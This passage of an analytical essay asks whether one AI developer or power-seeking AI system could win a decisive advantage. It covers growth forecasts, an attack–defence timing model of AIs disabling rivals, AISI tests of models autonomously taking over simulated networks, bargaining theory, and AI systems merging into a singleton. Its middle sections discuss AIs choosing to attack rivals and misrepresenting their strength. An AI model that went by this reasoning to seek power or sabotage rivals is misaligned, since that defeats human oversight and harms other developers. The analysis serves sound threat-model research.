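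The leader would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion worth of machines and its monopoly lasted another nine months, they would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AI reaches human level, and at that rate the same growth would take nearly nine years. Starting with $1 trillion is also a generous assumption, as that is about 25 times Anthropic's annualized spending on computing in late 2026.

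Davidson later decided that he should have started the clock when the rapid improvement in software ends, because the company's AI would be much better by then. This made success more plausible to him, though he would still bet against it. In the discussion, he suggested a company with a six-month lead, $250 billion of machines and a doubling time that starts at a month and then shortens. Those machines would have to double about every 17 days on average to pass $400 trillion in six months.

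A company has one advantage over a country, since its managers can refuse any sale that would help rivals catch up. But it would have to keep its own government from intervening during the months when it was visibly building the industrial base for a military power.

### Why most economists doubt the growth itself

All these routes assume growth far beyond what most economists expect. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked several groups to predict American economic growth. The median economist expected 2.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s, close to the current rate. If AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected 3.5 per cent, with a range of 1 to 7 per cent, and the median AI expert expected 5.3 per cent.

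Such rates would not let any country outgrow the rest of the world soon. If the United States grew by 5.3 per cent a year and everyone else by 2.5 per cent, the United States would need about 41 years to get from a quarter of world output to half. If it grew by 3.5 per cent, it would need more than a century.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, gives the economists' reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The economists also saw only a 14 per cent chance that AI would progress as fast as in the survey's most rapid scenario. But Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mostly from different views of how very capable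 AI would affect the economy, so faster AI progress alone may not resolve it.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, explain why growth might stay slow even with very capable AI. In their model, an economy needs many tasks, and unlimited amounts of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, so the tasks that people still do become "weak links" that hold back everything else. If automation continues as it has since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. They call these numbers preliminary.

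Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such bottlenecks exist but think growth could explode anyway. In one of their calculations, machines do some tasks in almost unlimited quantities and people move to the remaining ones. With a moderate bottleneck, output rises fourfold if machines do half of all tasks and 100-fold if they do 90 per cent. A 100-fold rise over 20 years would mean growth of about 26 per cent a year. The weakness of the calculation is that it assumes almost unlimited machine labour, while Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware of the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

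Using an estimate of how quickly new ideas get harder to find, they also calculate that once AI can replace workers in general, growth would keep accelerating only if doubling all machines and AI workers raised output by at least 60 per cent. They think this condition is easy to meet, and see about an even chance that this century will bring widespread automation followed by growth above 30 per cent a year. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which data and capital each produce only limited growth alone but runaway growth together, because more of either lets machines take over more tasks.

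These models differ less than their headline numbers do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, growth explodes once machines take over the last weak links. The survey's rapid scenario still left people some tasks, and Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that adoption might lag. The forecasts therefore don't directly test Davidson's assumption that AI and robots can do all work. They are good evidence against expecting anyone to outgrow the world in the next decade or two, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation.

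Evidence that AI is speeding up its own research doesn't show that the leader could outgrow everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this research loop could be strong without transforming the economy, because economic effects depend on broader abilities that benefit less from better training methods. A leader could have far better software than anyone else and still have to wait for factories to be built.

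Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software could add little to growth and still help someone do great harm by hacking the financial system. A leader might therefore be able to cripple a rival's economy long before outgrowing it.

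## Whether the leader could disable its rivals

A leader does not need a larger economy than its rivals if it can disable them first. Timing matters because an attack that would succeed today may fail in three months, once the rivals have better AI. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this timing in a draft paper on what they call the *polarity problem*. They ask how likely a unipolar outcome is if somebody builds AI that plans strategically and seeks power.

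### A race between attack and defence

The simplest version has two AI systems, one of which starts first. Each system's takeoff begins when it comes into existence and ends when it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. An attack is any action that would permanently disempower a rival with no defence in place. *Attack time* is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack, and *defence time* is how long it needs to prepare a defence. *Lag time* is the leader's lead in clock time, measured from the start of its takeoff to the start of the second system's.

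Counting from the day the leader starts, the leader can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The follower is safe after the lag time plus its own takeoff and defence times. One system therefore wins if

takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time.

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels out:

attack time < lag time + defence time.

Suppose takeoff lasts 200 days for each AI and the follower is 30 days behind the leader. After takeoff, the leader needs 20 days to attack and the follower needs 10 to defend itself. The leader strikes on day 220, before the follower would be safe on day 240, so the leader wins. If takeoff lasted 2,000 days, both dates would move back by 1,800 days and the leader would still win. If the attack took 50 days, the follower would be safe ten days before it came. The rule favours the attacker, since a follower that can defend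 itself as fast as the leader can attack still loses by the length of the lag.

Bostrom, by contrast, thought the shape of the takeoff mattered. In an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to become a strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then has a strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI drives most of its own improvement. In the simple model this gap in ability makes no difference, because a finished defence always works, however much cleverer the attacker is. That is hard to believe, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff would matter if the chance of success depended on relative ability.

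Takeoff time also cancels out only if it is the same for both systems. If the leader in the example above spent 25 extra days making its system safe, it would strike on day 245, five days too late.

The speed at which the systems act after takeoff can change the outcome. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, attack time is 100, defence time is 50 and lag time is 51. The leader wins because its attack time is less than the defence and lag times combined, which is 101. They then suppose that the systems have fewer resources, such as computing power, so that attacking and defending both take 50 per cent longer. Attack time rises to 150 and defence time to 75, while the lag stays at 51. Both systems survive because 150 is more than the new total of 126.

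In the first case, a slowdown of just 3 per cent would have saved the follower. Slowing both sides helps the follower here only because attacking takes longer than defending. With an attack time of 50 and a defence time of 100, no slowdown would save it. Scarce chips might also delay the follower's development and so lengthen the lag.

If both sides instead became ten times as fast, attack time would be 10 and defence time 5, so the leader would win with any lag longer than 5. A lag of a few weeks can therefore be too short for the leader to win when both systems are slow but long enough when both are fast.

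### How likely a single winner is

Nobody knows how long the lag, the attack and the defence would last, but their order is often enough to settle the outcome. If either the lag or the defence is longer than the attack, the two together must be longer too. This covers four of the six possible orders, ignoring ties. The last column gives the probabilities for an example where the lag is probably months, while attacks and defences take days.

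| Order, longest first | Outcome | Probability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | One winner | 0.70 |
| Lag, defence, attack | One winner | 0.20 |
| Defence, attack, lag | One winner | 0.01 |
| Defence, lag, attack | One winner | 0.01 |
| Attack, lag, defence | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |
| Attack, defence, lag | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |

In this example, the chance of a single winner is at least 0.92, the sum of the first four rows. It could be higher because the leader can also win when the attack takes longest, as it did with times of 100, 50 and 51.

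A more exact method gives each time a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. In the next table, the number after ± is the standard deviation, a measure of the uncertainty in each time. The first two rows are Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's, and the other two are variations on the second row.

| Lag | Attack | Defence | Chance of one winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | almost 1 |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | 0.003 |
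| 30 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | 0.75 |
| 15 ± 10 | 30 ± 10 | 3 ± 1 | 0.20 |

In the second row, lag plus defence is on average 12 units shorter than the attack. The standard deviation of that difference is the square root of 9 + 9 + 1, or about 4.4. The leader wins only if lag plus defence takes longer than the attack, which requires a difference at least 2.75 standard deviations above its average. The chance of that is about 0.3 per cent. Doubling the lag raises it to 75 per cent. Keeping the averages but assuming much more uncertainty raises it to 20 per cent, so the 0.3 per cent figure depends on knowing the times unusually well.

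Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that the attack will probably take less time than either the lag or the defence. On public evidence, the best American models are about half a year ahead of the best Chinese ones, while the top American companies are often only weeks apart. An attack that took a few days would be over within either lag. So if the model's assumptions hold and the leader chooses to attack, a single winner is likely even in a close race.

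### When an attack would be worth the risk

In the simplest model the leader always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next let it weigh the possible results. If *p* is its chance of success, it attacks when

*p* × value of winning + (1 − *p*) × value of failing > value of not attacking.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader and leaving its rival alone is worth 60. If a failed attack is worth 50, attacking has the higher expected value once its chance of success exceeds 20 per cent. That threshold rises to 60 per cent if failure is worth nothing, and to 90 per cent if failure is worth minus 300. If failing is no worse than never having tried, any chance of success is enough.

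A failed attacker might lose trade with its intended victim or suffer retaliation. But if the leader holds back, the rival may later overtake and attack it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds that a leader almost certain of victory would have reason to use the first method that works, since its rivals might catch up while it waited for a better one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a heavy penalty. They also conclude that followers will almost always try to defend themselves, because being disabled is so much worse than wasting some effort on defence.

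Their conclusion concerns AI systems that act for themselves. People who control an obedient AI would be more cautious about attacking rivals, because a company's managers could go to prison even if the attack worked, and a state's failed attack on another great power could lead to war.

The follower might also strike first, but it would succeed against a leader that defends itself only if lag time plus attack time is less than defence time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still expect leaders to prefer attack to defence, because a failed attack and a successful defence both end in a long hostile stand-off. This understates the risk of a failed attack, because a leader that has spent its time preparing one may have no defence when the surviving rival hits back.

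They also consider systems that do not know whether they are ahead. Such a system has less reason to expect its attack to succeed and more reason to fear being attacked, which they think makes defence more attractive. But the effect may be weak in the cases that matter most. Suppose the lag is 180 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 60. A system that is behind can't save itself by defending, because its rival would strike long before the defence was ready, and a system that is ahead wins by attacking. Not knowing its position therefore gives a system little reason to choose defence over attack, unless failure would do it serious harm or a defence has a fair chance of being ready in time.

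Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose, among other things, giving AI systems less information about their opponents' abilities. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the opposite, because firms in it found restraint harder to sustain when progress was hidden. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that information usually helps prevent wars, but it does so by making bargains possible, and they assume that the AI systems cannot bargain.

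### What more rivals change

With more than two systems, a unipolar outcome requires the leader to disable all the others. If it has a 0.9 chance of disabling each of ten rivals and the results are independent, its chance of disabling all ten is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, even though it would disable nine on average. To have a 0.9 chance of disabling all ten, it would need a chance of about 0.99 against each.

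If the rivals share the same weaknesses, the attacks succeed or fail together and the chance of defeating all ten stays near 0.9. If only five share their weaknesses and the attacks on the other five succeed or fail independently, the chance is about 0.53. Ten companies that rent computers from the same cloud provider and run the same software may therefore be little safer than one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend more variety among AI systems because an attacker would need longer to prepare a separate attack on each kind.

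Disabling more rivals can also take the leader longer. If each attack takes ten days and the leader carries them out one after another, ten attacks take 100 days. If the lag and defence time for every rival add up to 65 days, the leader would defeat six rivals before the other four were ready. A leader with enough chips could instead run many copies of its AI and attack all ten at once. It would probably want to do this anyway, because the first attack would warn the other rivals.

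### Certain outcomes, single rounds and permanent defeat

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that an attack always succeeds against an undefended rival and always fails against a defended one. They suggest replacing this with a formula from the economics of conflict, in which the leader's chance of success is

*x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*),

where *x* and *y* are the computing power that leader and follower put into the conflict, and *m* measures how much an advantage counts. The same formula can compare their abilities. If a four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as the follower, its chance of success is 67 per cent with *m* at 1 and 80 per cent with *m* at 2. In a takeoff fast enough for the same lead to make it 16 times as capable, the chances are 94 and 99.6 per cent. Takeoff speed then matters a great deal, as Bostrom thought.

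The model also has only one round, whereas a real leader could try again. Five independent attempts with a 30 per cent chance each would give it an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but the attempts would be independent only if the victim learned nothing from the failures. A victim that notices an attack can repair the weakness, warn the others and perhaps strike back. Repeated attempts therefore help the attacker only if they go unnoticed, and otherwise hurt it. No defence lasts for ever, though, because every change to a system can introduce new weaknesses.

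The hardest assumption to accept is that an attack would disable a rival permanently. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) quotes and disputes Bostrom's claim that a superintelligent front-runner could gain "permanent control by disabling the competing projects". If the leader deleted a rival's models, the rival would still have its staff, its chips and possibly an offline backup. Without a backup, it could start from an open-weight model or train a new model in perhaps three to six months. To keep the rival out of the race, the leader would have to continue attacking it, seize its hardware or get a government to shut it down.

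Temporary damage can still help the leader. If ability doubles every four months and an attack sets a rival back by six, a four-month lead grows to ten months, and the leader goes from twice to almost six times as capable as the rival. That would make the next attack easier. A leader could therefore win through repeated sabotage even if no single attack was decisive.

The model is much less informative about states. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein had computer security in mind, and they think a conflict between AI and humanity would be more like a conventional war. A state that loses its best AI can still have an army and perhaps nuclear weapons, whose control systems can be kept off computer networks, as IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out.

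The model also assumes that the follower can start to defend itself only after its own takeoff, so a developer four months behind is defenceless for those four months. A real developer would have security staff and AI about four months behind the leader's, and it could start preparing much earlier. If the lag is 120 days, an attack takes one day and a defence takes 30, the follower would be safe if it started about a month before the leader's system was ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend this kind of head start, in which engineers repair a system's weaknesses in advance. However, the follower would have to prepare with weaker AI than the attacker would use.

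### Whether computer security favours the attacker

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that whether attackers have the advantage over defenders depends on how much effort both sides make. Security experts often say that attackers have it, because they need to find only one weakness while defenders have to find them all. The paper models the search for *zero-days*, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the developers and users do not.

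Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender search separately. Each flaw the attacker finds is useful only if the defender has missed it. If the attacker finds 50 and the defender also finds 50, about half of the attacker's discoveries are already known to the defender, which leaves 25. In general, the number of useful flaws is

flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws the defender has missed.

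| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Flaws left for the attacker to use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides increase their efforts equally, the attacker gains at first, because the two rarely find the same flaws. Once each side has found half the flaws, further effort helps the defender, because few flaws are left to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for armies defending a border, and think it may also apply to drone swarms but probably not to missile defence.

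Better AI tools help both attackers and defenders find more software flaws, so they could benefit attackers first and defenders later. The tools might also lead both sides to the same flaws. If attacker and defender each found the same 50, the attacker would have nothing to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. In the long run, they expect defenders to benefit if the tools find most flaws faster than new ones appear. That is less certain now that AI writes much of the software.

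A race between unequal AI systems differs from their model, in which enough effort uncovers every flaw. Suppose the leader's AI can find all 100 flaws, while the follower's can find only the 60 easiest, however long it searches. The leader then always has 40 flaws that the follower can't find. More money won't help the follower, which needs better AI or access to the leader's. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) likewise argues that it matters who has access to the best systems and how far ahead of the rest those systems are.

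Defenders must also repair the flaws they find. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that browsers such as Chrome get frequent updates, while the software that runs critical infrastructure can go unrepaired for years or decades. It concludes that AI often favours the attacker. An AI company is in a better position than a power grid because it can change its own systems quickly, but it still depends on electricity and other companies' software.

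Defenders already benefit from AI. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) says that AI has traditionally helped them do more defensive work. The UK's AI Security Institute spent two weeks using several leading models to look for flaws in a test version of its own research platform. It found and fixed several real problems, including a flaw in its cloud system that would have let an attacker pose as another user. The institute's staff had evidently missed that flaw until then.

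### What AI could do to simulated networks in 2026

AISI also measures how well AI systems carry out cyberattacks. It builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can take them over without human help. The table lists the main results of 2026.

| Date | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
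| May | The Last Ones | A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower (undefended) | The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on separate expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of hacking tasks models can complete 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend.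 A few months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

AISI and a security company built Zero Energy to be much harder than the earlier networks, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. It has stronger protections, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that nobody deliberately planted a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on its first attempt. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

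These results support the attacker's side of the polarity model. A takeover that takes less than a day is far shorter than almost any lag between developers. The difference between models was also abrupt. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones. Yet it failed every time on Zero Energy, where its successors succeeded every time. A modest lead can therefore be the difference between a system that cannot break into a given network and one that always can, so *m* in the formula for conflict may be large. The defences that stopped the older model also failed against the newer ones, so a follower that relies on defences it tested against its own AI may be vulnerable to the leader's.

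But the network had no security team, and no person or AI responded to the attack, although individual computers had automatic protection. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's standard protections. The network was small and had no cloud services, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could get past a capable security team. He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Bigger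 budgets, better software around the models or human guidance could improve the results.

### Against a rival with comparable AI

None of these tests included an AI defender of similar ability to the attacker. A rival company a month behind could use its own best model to search its systems for weaknesses every day, watch its network for intruders and rebuild damaged computers. It could defend itself without matching the leader's skill at attacking, provided it noticed the intrusion and cut it off before the damage was done. The models in AISI's earlier tests were not penalized for setting off alarms, so those results don't show how well they would do if they had to stay hidden.

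Haigh advised organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours rather than days, roughly the pace they would need against an attack that takes 15 hours. A company might manage this if it let AI repair its systems automatically, but not if a committee had to approve each change.

The tests also had a much narrower goal than disabling a developer. In Zero Energy, the models had to gain control of one part of a company's network. To put an AI company out of the race, an attacker would have to find and destroy its models and their backups, and then prevent it from rebuilding. An attack can cause serious disruption without destroying the organization it targets. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack left some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions out of action for days.

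Access to the leader's AI could matter as much as the lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones as time for defenders to prepare, because defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Defenders have this advantage only while the leading developer sells them its best model. If the leader is the attacker and keeps that model to itself, it can use those months to attack.

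A leader is therefore much more likely to be able to disable distant followers than close ones. By late 2026 a leading system could probably break into many poorly defended organisations, which may include smaller AI developers and university laboratories. There is much weaker evidence that it could disable a company with nearly equal AI, good security and a few weeks' warning. If even one such company remained a serious rival, the outcome would still be multipolar.

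## Mergers, bargains and takeovers without an attack

A leader can also end up with fewer rivals without attacking them. It can buy a rival company, or a government can put several developers under one management. Two AI systems might agree to build a joint successor, or one system might persuade others to work for it. People call all of these "absorbing" another AI, but they transfer different things. A buyer gets staff, chips, customers and the weights of a model, which it may then switch off. A joint successor would carry on the aims of both systems. An absorbed developer or system stops being a pole only if somebody else can overrule it.

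### Buying or combining developers

In September 2026 the chip company Nvidia agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download open-weight models. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), the site holds over three million models, and more than 200,000 companies use it. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Commenters pointed out that Nvidia could still make the models run fastest on its own hardware.

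NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic channel for distributing AI. The questions, which accompany a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden, may not lead to any action. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* adds that officials have also examined a 2025 agreement in which Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a chip start-up, and hired its engineers. Such a deal can transfer much of a company's value without a purchase.

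Huang resigned in November, which raised doubts about Nvidia's commitment to open models, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia still expected to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027.

In the year's other large purchase, SpaceX, the rocket company led by xAI founder Elon Musk, paid $60 billion in shares for the maker of Cursor, a programming tool. OpenAI then announced that it would withdraw its models from Cursor in November because it could not be sure that SpaceX would respect its contract. A developer that buys a company dependent on rivals' models may therefore lose part of what it paid for.

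Neither purchase removes a frontier developer. Hugging Face mainly distributes other people's models, and Cursor relied partly on models built by others. The price of Hugging Face would cover only about four months of Anthropic's spending on computing. The Hugging Face deal could still slow followers if Nvidia made open-weight models harder to find or to run on other chips. But developers could publish their weights elsewhere, which would limit Nvidia's control.

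Mergers between the leading developers would change much more. An undated forum post, *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?*, predicts that such mergers might leave only two or three major companies within two years. It argues that if competitors can copy OpenAI's algorithms within 6–12 months, the remaining advantage is computing power, so smaller developers have good reason to pool theirs. At recent rates of growth in spending and efficiency, three developers with equal budgets would gain about five months on everyone else by pooling them.

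AI could also make very large companies easier to run. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI, argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that the difficulty of coordinating human employees limits how big companies grow. Copies of an AI that all served the same person would be easier to coordinate, so one owner could run a much larger part of the economy.

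So far the leading developers have not merged. In November 2023, after dismissing its chief executive Sam Altman, OpenAI's board discussed a merger with Anthropic, according to press reports, but no merger followed. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

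OpenAI had wide discretion over this promise, because it would judge whether a rival shared its values and it left the details to later agreements. In late 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic and Google. If it ever kept the promise, the leader could gain the help of OpenAI's staff and chips, and the race would have one fewer contender.

A government could order developers to combine instead of waiting for them to agree. The main effect would be on other countries, because the combined project would have a longer lead over them.

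### Why rivals usually prefer a bargain

A side that expects to win a fight may still do better by making a deal. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, starts from the fact that fighting destroys things of value. If both sides could agree beforehand to roughly the terms a war would produce, they could share what the war would have destroyed.

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1. A would win a war with a probability of 0.8, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. On average, war gives A 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and B 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Any agreement that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9 of the prize is therefore better for both. In general, the range runs from

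*p* − A's cost to *p* + B's cost,

where *p* is A's chance of winning. If *p* is 0.95, war is worth −0.05 to B, so B would rather hand over the whole prize than fight. A very strong leader might therefore absorb a rival without firing a shot.

Bostrom worried about AIs that would gamble more readily than people. Even such an AI would prefer the deal to a war, because the deal avoids the losses of fighting. Only an AI that liked risk for its own sake might refuse every division.

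Fearon also assumes that the sides can divide the prize. He thinks they usually can, by adding payments, linking the dispute to other issues or drawing lots. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

Rational leaders can still fail to reach a deal because each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reasons to mislead. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50 per cent if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but could not prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win, which would have made winning harder.

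Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.9, but B puts A's chance at only 0.6. With the same costs as before, A insists on at least 0.8 of the prize and B will concede at most 0.7, so no deal satisfies both. This happens whenever A's estimate exceeds B's by more than the combined cost of fighting.

This problem could be severe for rival AI developers. A leader that wanted to prove it could break into a rival's network might have to reveal the flaws it would use, and the rival would then fix them.

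### When the weaker side fights early

Bargains can also fail when both sides agree on how strong each is, because one of them expects to become stronger and cannot bind itself to keep its promises.

Suppose A and B now share a prize worth 1 in every period, and each period counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. A would win a war today with probability 0.8, but from the next period on that probability rises to 0.95. A war costs each side 0.1 once, and the winner keeps the whole prize for ever. From the second period on, A can demand 0.96 of the prize, since B would then accept the remaining 0.04 rather than fight. The table shows what each of B's options today is worth to B.

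| What happens | Value to B over all periods |
|---|---|
| B fights now | 1.9 |
| B accepts peace and gets the whole prize in the first period, then 0.04 | 1.36 |
| A binds itself to give B 0.2 in every period | 2 |

Without a binding promise, B fights now, even if A offers it everything in the first period. A would also have preferred the binding promise, which is worth 8 to A, to a war, which is worth 7.9. But nobody could hold A to the promise once A was stronger. Fearon stresses that the weaker side may fight even if it doesn't fear an attack, because it expects very bad terms in the coming peace.

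B fights early when

δ × *p*₂ − *p*₁ > B's cost × (1 − δ)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and δ is how much the next period counts compared with this one. With chances of 0.8 and 0.95, B fights if δ is above about 0.845. If δ is 0.9, a rise from 0.8 to 0.85 would not be enough to make B fight, but if δ is 0.99, even a rise to 0.81 would be.

This makes a bargain harder to keep in a fast takeoff. If a leader's chances could jump within weeks, the next period would count for almost as much as the present one, and followers would have a strong reason to act before the jump. A slow takeoff gives the leader more time to offer concessions that offset its growing strength.

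An advantage in striking first can also rule out a stable deal. Suppose A would win with a probability of 0.9 if it struck first but only 0.6 if B did. If the prize is worth 1 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, A could expect 0.8 from striking first and B could expect 0.3. A stable deal would have to give each side at least that much, but the total is 1.1, which is more than the prize is worth. Repeated dealings don't help, because a side eliminated by a first strike can't retaliate later.

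Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states are often this large, and thinks they more often make other disputes harder to settle. These advantages could be larger between AI systems if a strike against an unprepared rival always worked, as it does in the attack–defence model.

### Whether AI systems could keep a bargain

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect both of Fearon's problems to arise between power-seeking AI systems. Each system would privately know its abilities and how much it would concede, and would have reasons to misrepresent both. The follower would also gain little by making concessions, because the leader could take them and attack anyway. If the leader's chance of success stayed the same or grew, its gains from the bargain would make an attack more attractive.

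Fearon describes a similar case among states, in which what is conceded is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, largely because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. A developer would be in the same position if a stronger rival asked it to surrender its chips. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies these disputes, preventive wars against a rising rival, and first strikes.

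Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow two exceptions. Developers could build AI systems to tell each other the truth and keep their promises, or trade could be so profitable that the leader would prefer to leave the follower alone. If trade did restrain the leader, a multipolar outcome would be more likely.

Fearon's work suggests that a rising state can also avoid being attacked by giving away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory, for example, were once expected to let their rivals gain some too. A leading AI developer could similarly give rivals access to its best model or some of its chips, but the gift would have to be hard to take back. Access over the internet would not be enough because the leader could cut it off at any time, whereas rivals could keep published weights.

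In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges (2021) argues that even well-aligned AI systems could fail to reach a bargain with each other, with catastrophic results, and that people cannot safely leave the problem for the systems to solve. Torges thinks developers are better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted systems that will succeed them.

### Building a joint successor

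Some AI systems might avoid broken promises by merging. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares them with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of this, but the managers of the new company have interests of their own. Two AI systems could merge by building a third AI that pursued a weighted average of their goals and giving it all their information and property.

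The two systems would need to inspect the new AI only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI was running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

He saw a possible limit for minds that could not merge and instead rewrote themselves to share the same goals. They might need a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so, and once only two groups remained, there would be no third party.

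The weights would presumably depend on each system's bargaining power, but they would not directly determine each system's share of resources. Suppose the stronger system's goals have a weight of 0.8 and the weaker one's 0.2. If the value each system gets from resources grows logarithmically, so that each extra unit is worth less than the last, the successor will divide them 80 to 20. If every unit is worth the same, the successor will give everything to the stronger system's goals, because a unit spent on them counts for 0.8, while a unit spent on the weaker system's goals counts for only 0.2. The weaker system would refuse that merger and ask for a fixed division instead.

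Dai soon found other mergers that fail. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), he imagined one AI that wants to turn at least 60 per cent of the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn at least 60 per cent into staples. Neither values any smaller amount. A successor that maximised the average of their goals would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, so the AI with the less likely goal would refuse to merge.

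They could draw lots before building the successor, but this works only if the loser accepts the result. If A had an 80 per cent chance of winning the draw, and an 80 per cent chance of winning a war if it lost the draw, A would get its way 96 per cent of the time. B would foresee this and might not take part.

Different beliefs can also prevent a merger. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe and value its contents at 3. To guess the combination once, each AI must give up something it values at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination, so each expects to get 2.7 by guessing. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance. It would expect only 1.35 from a guess and would leave the safe alone, so both AIs would rather stay separate.

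*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that parties with different beliefs should generally agree to a weighted average whose weights shift towards the party whose predictions turn out better, rather than a fixed one. If two parties start with equal weights and an event occurs that one thought 90 per cent likely and the other 30 per cent, the weights become 75 and 25 per cent. Each party accepts this beforehand because it expects its own predictions to be more accurate.

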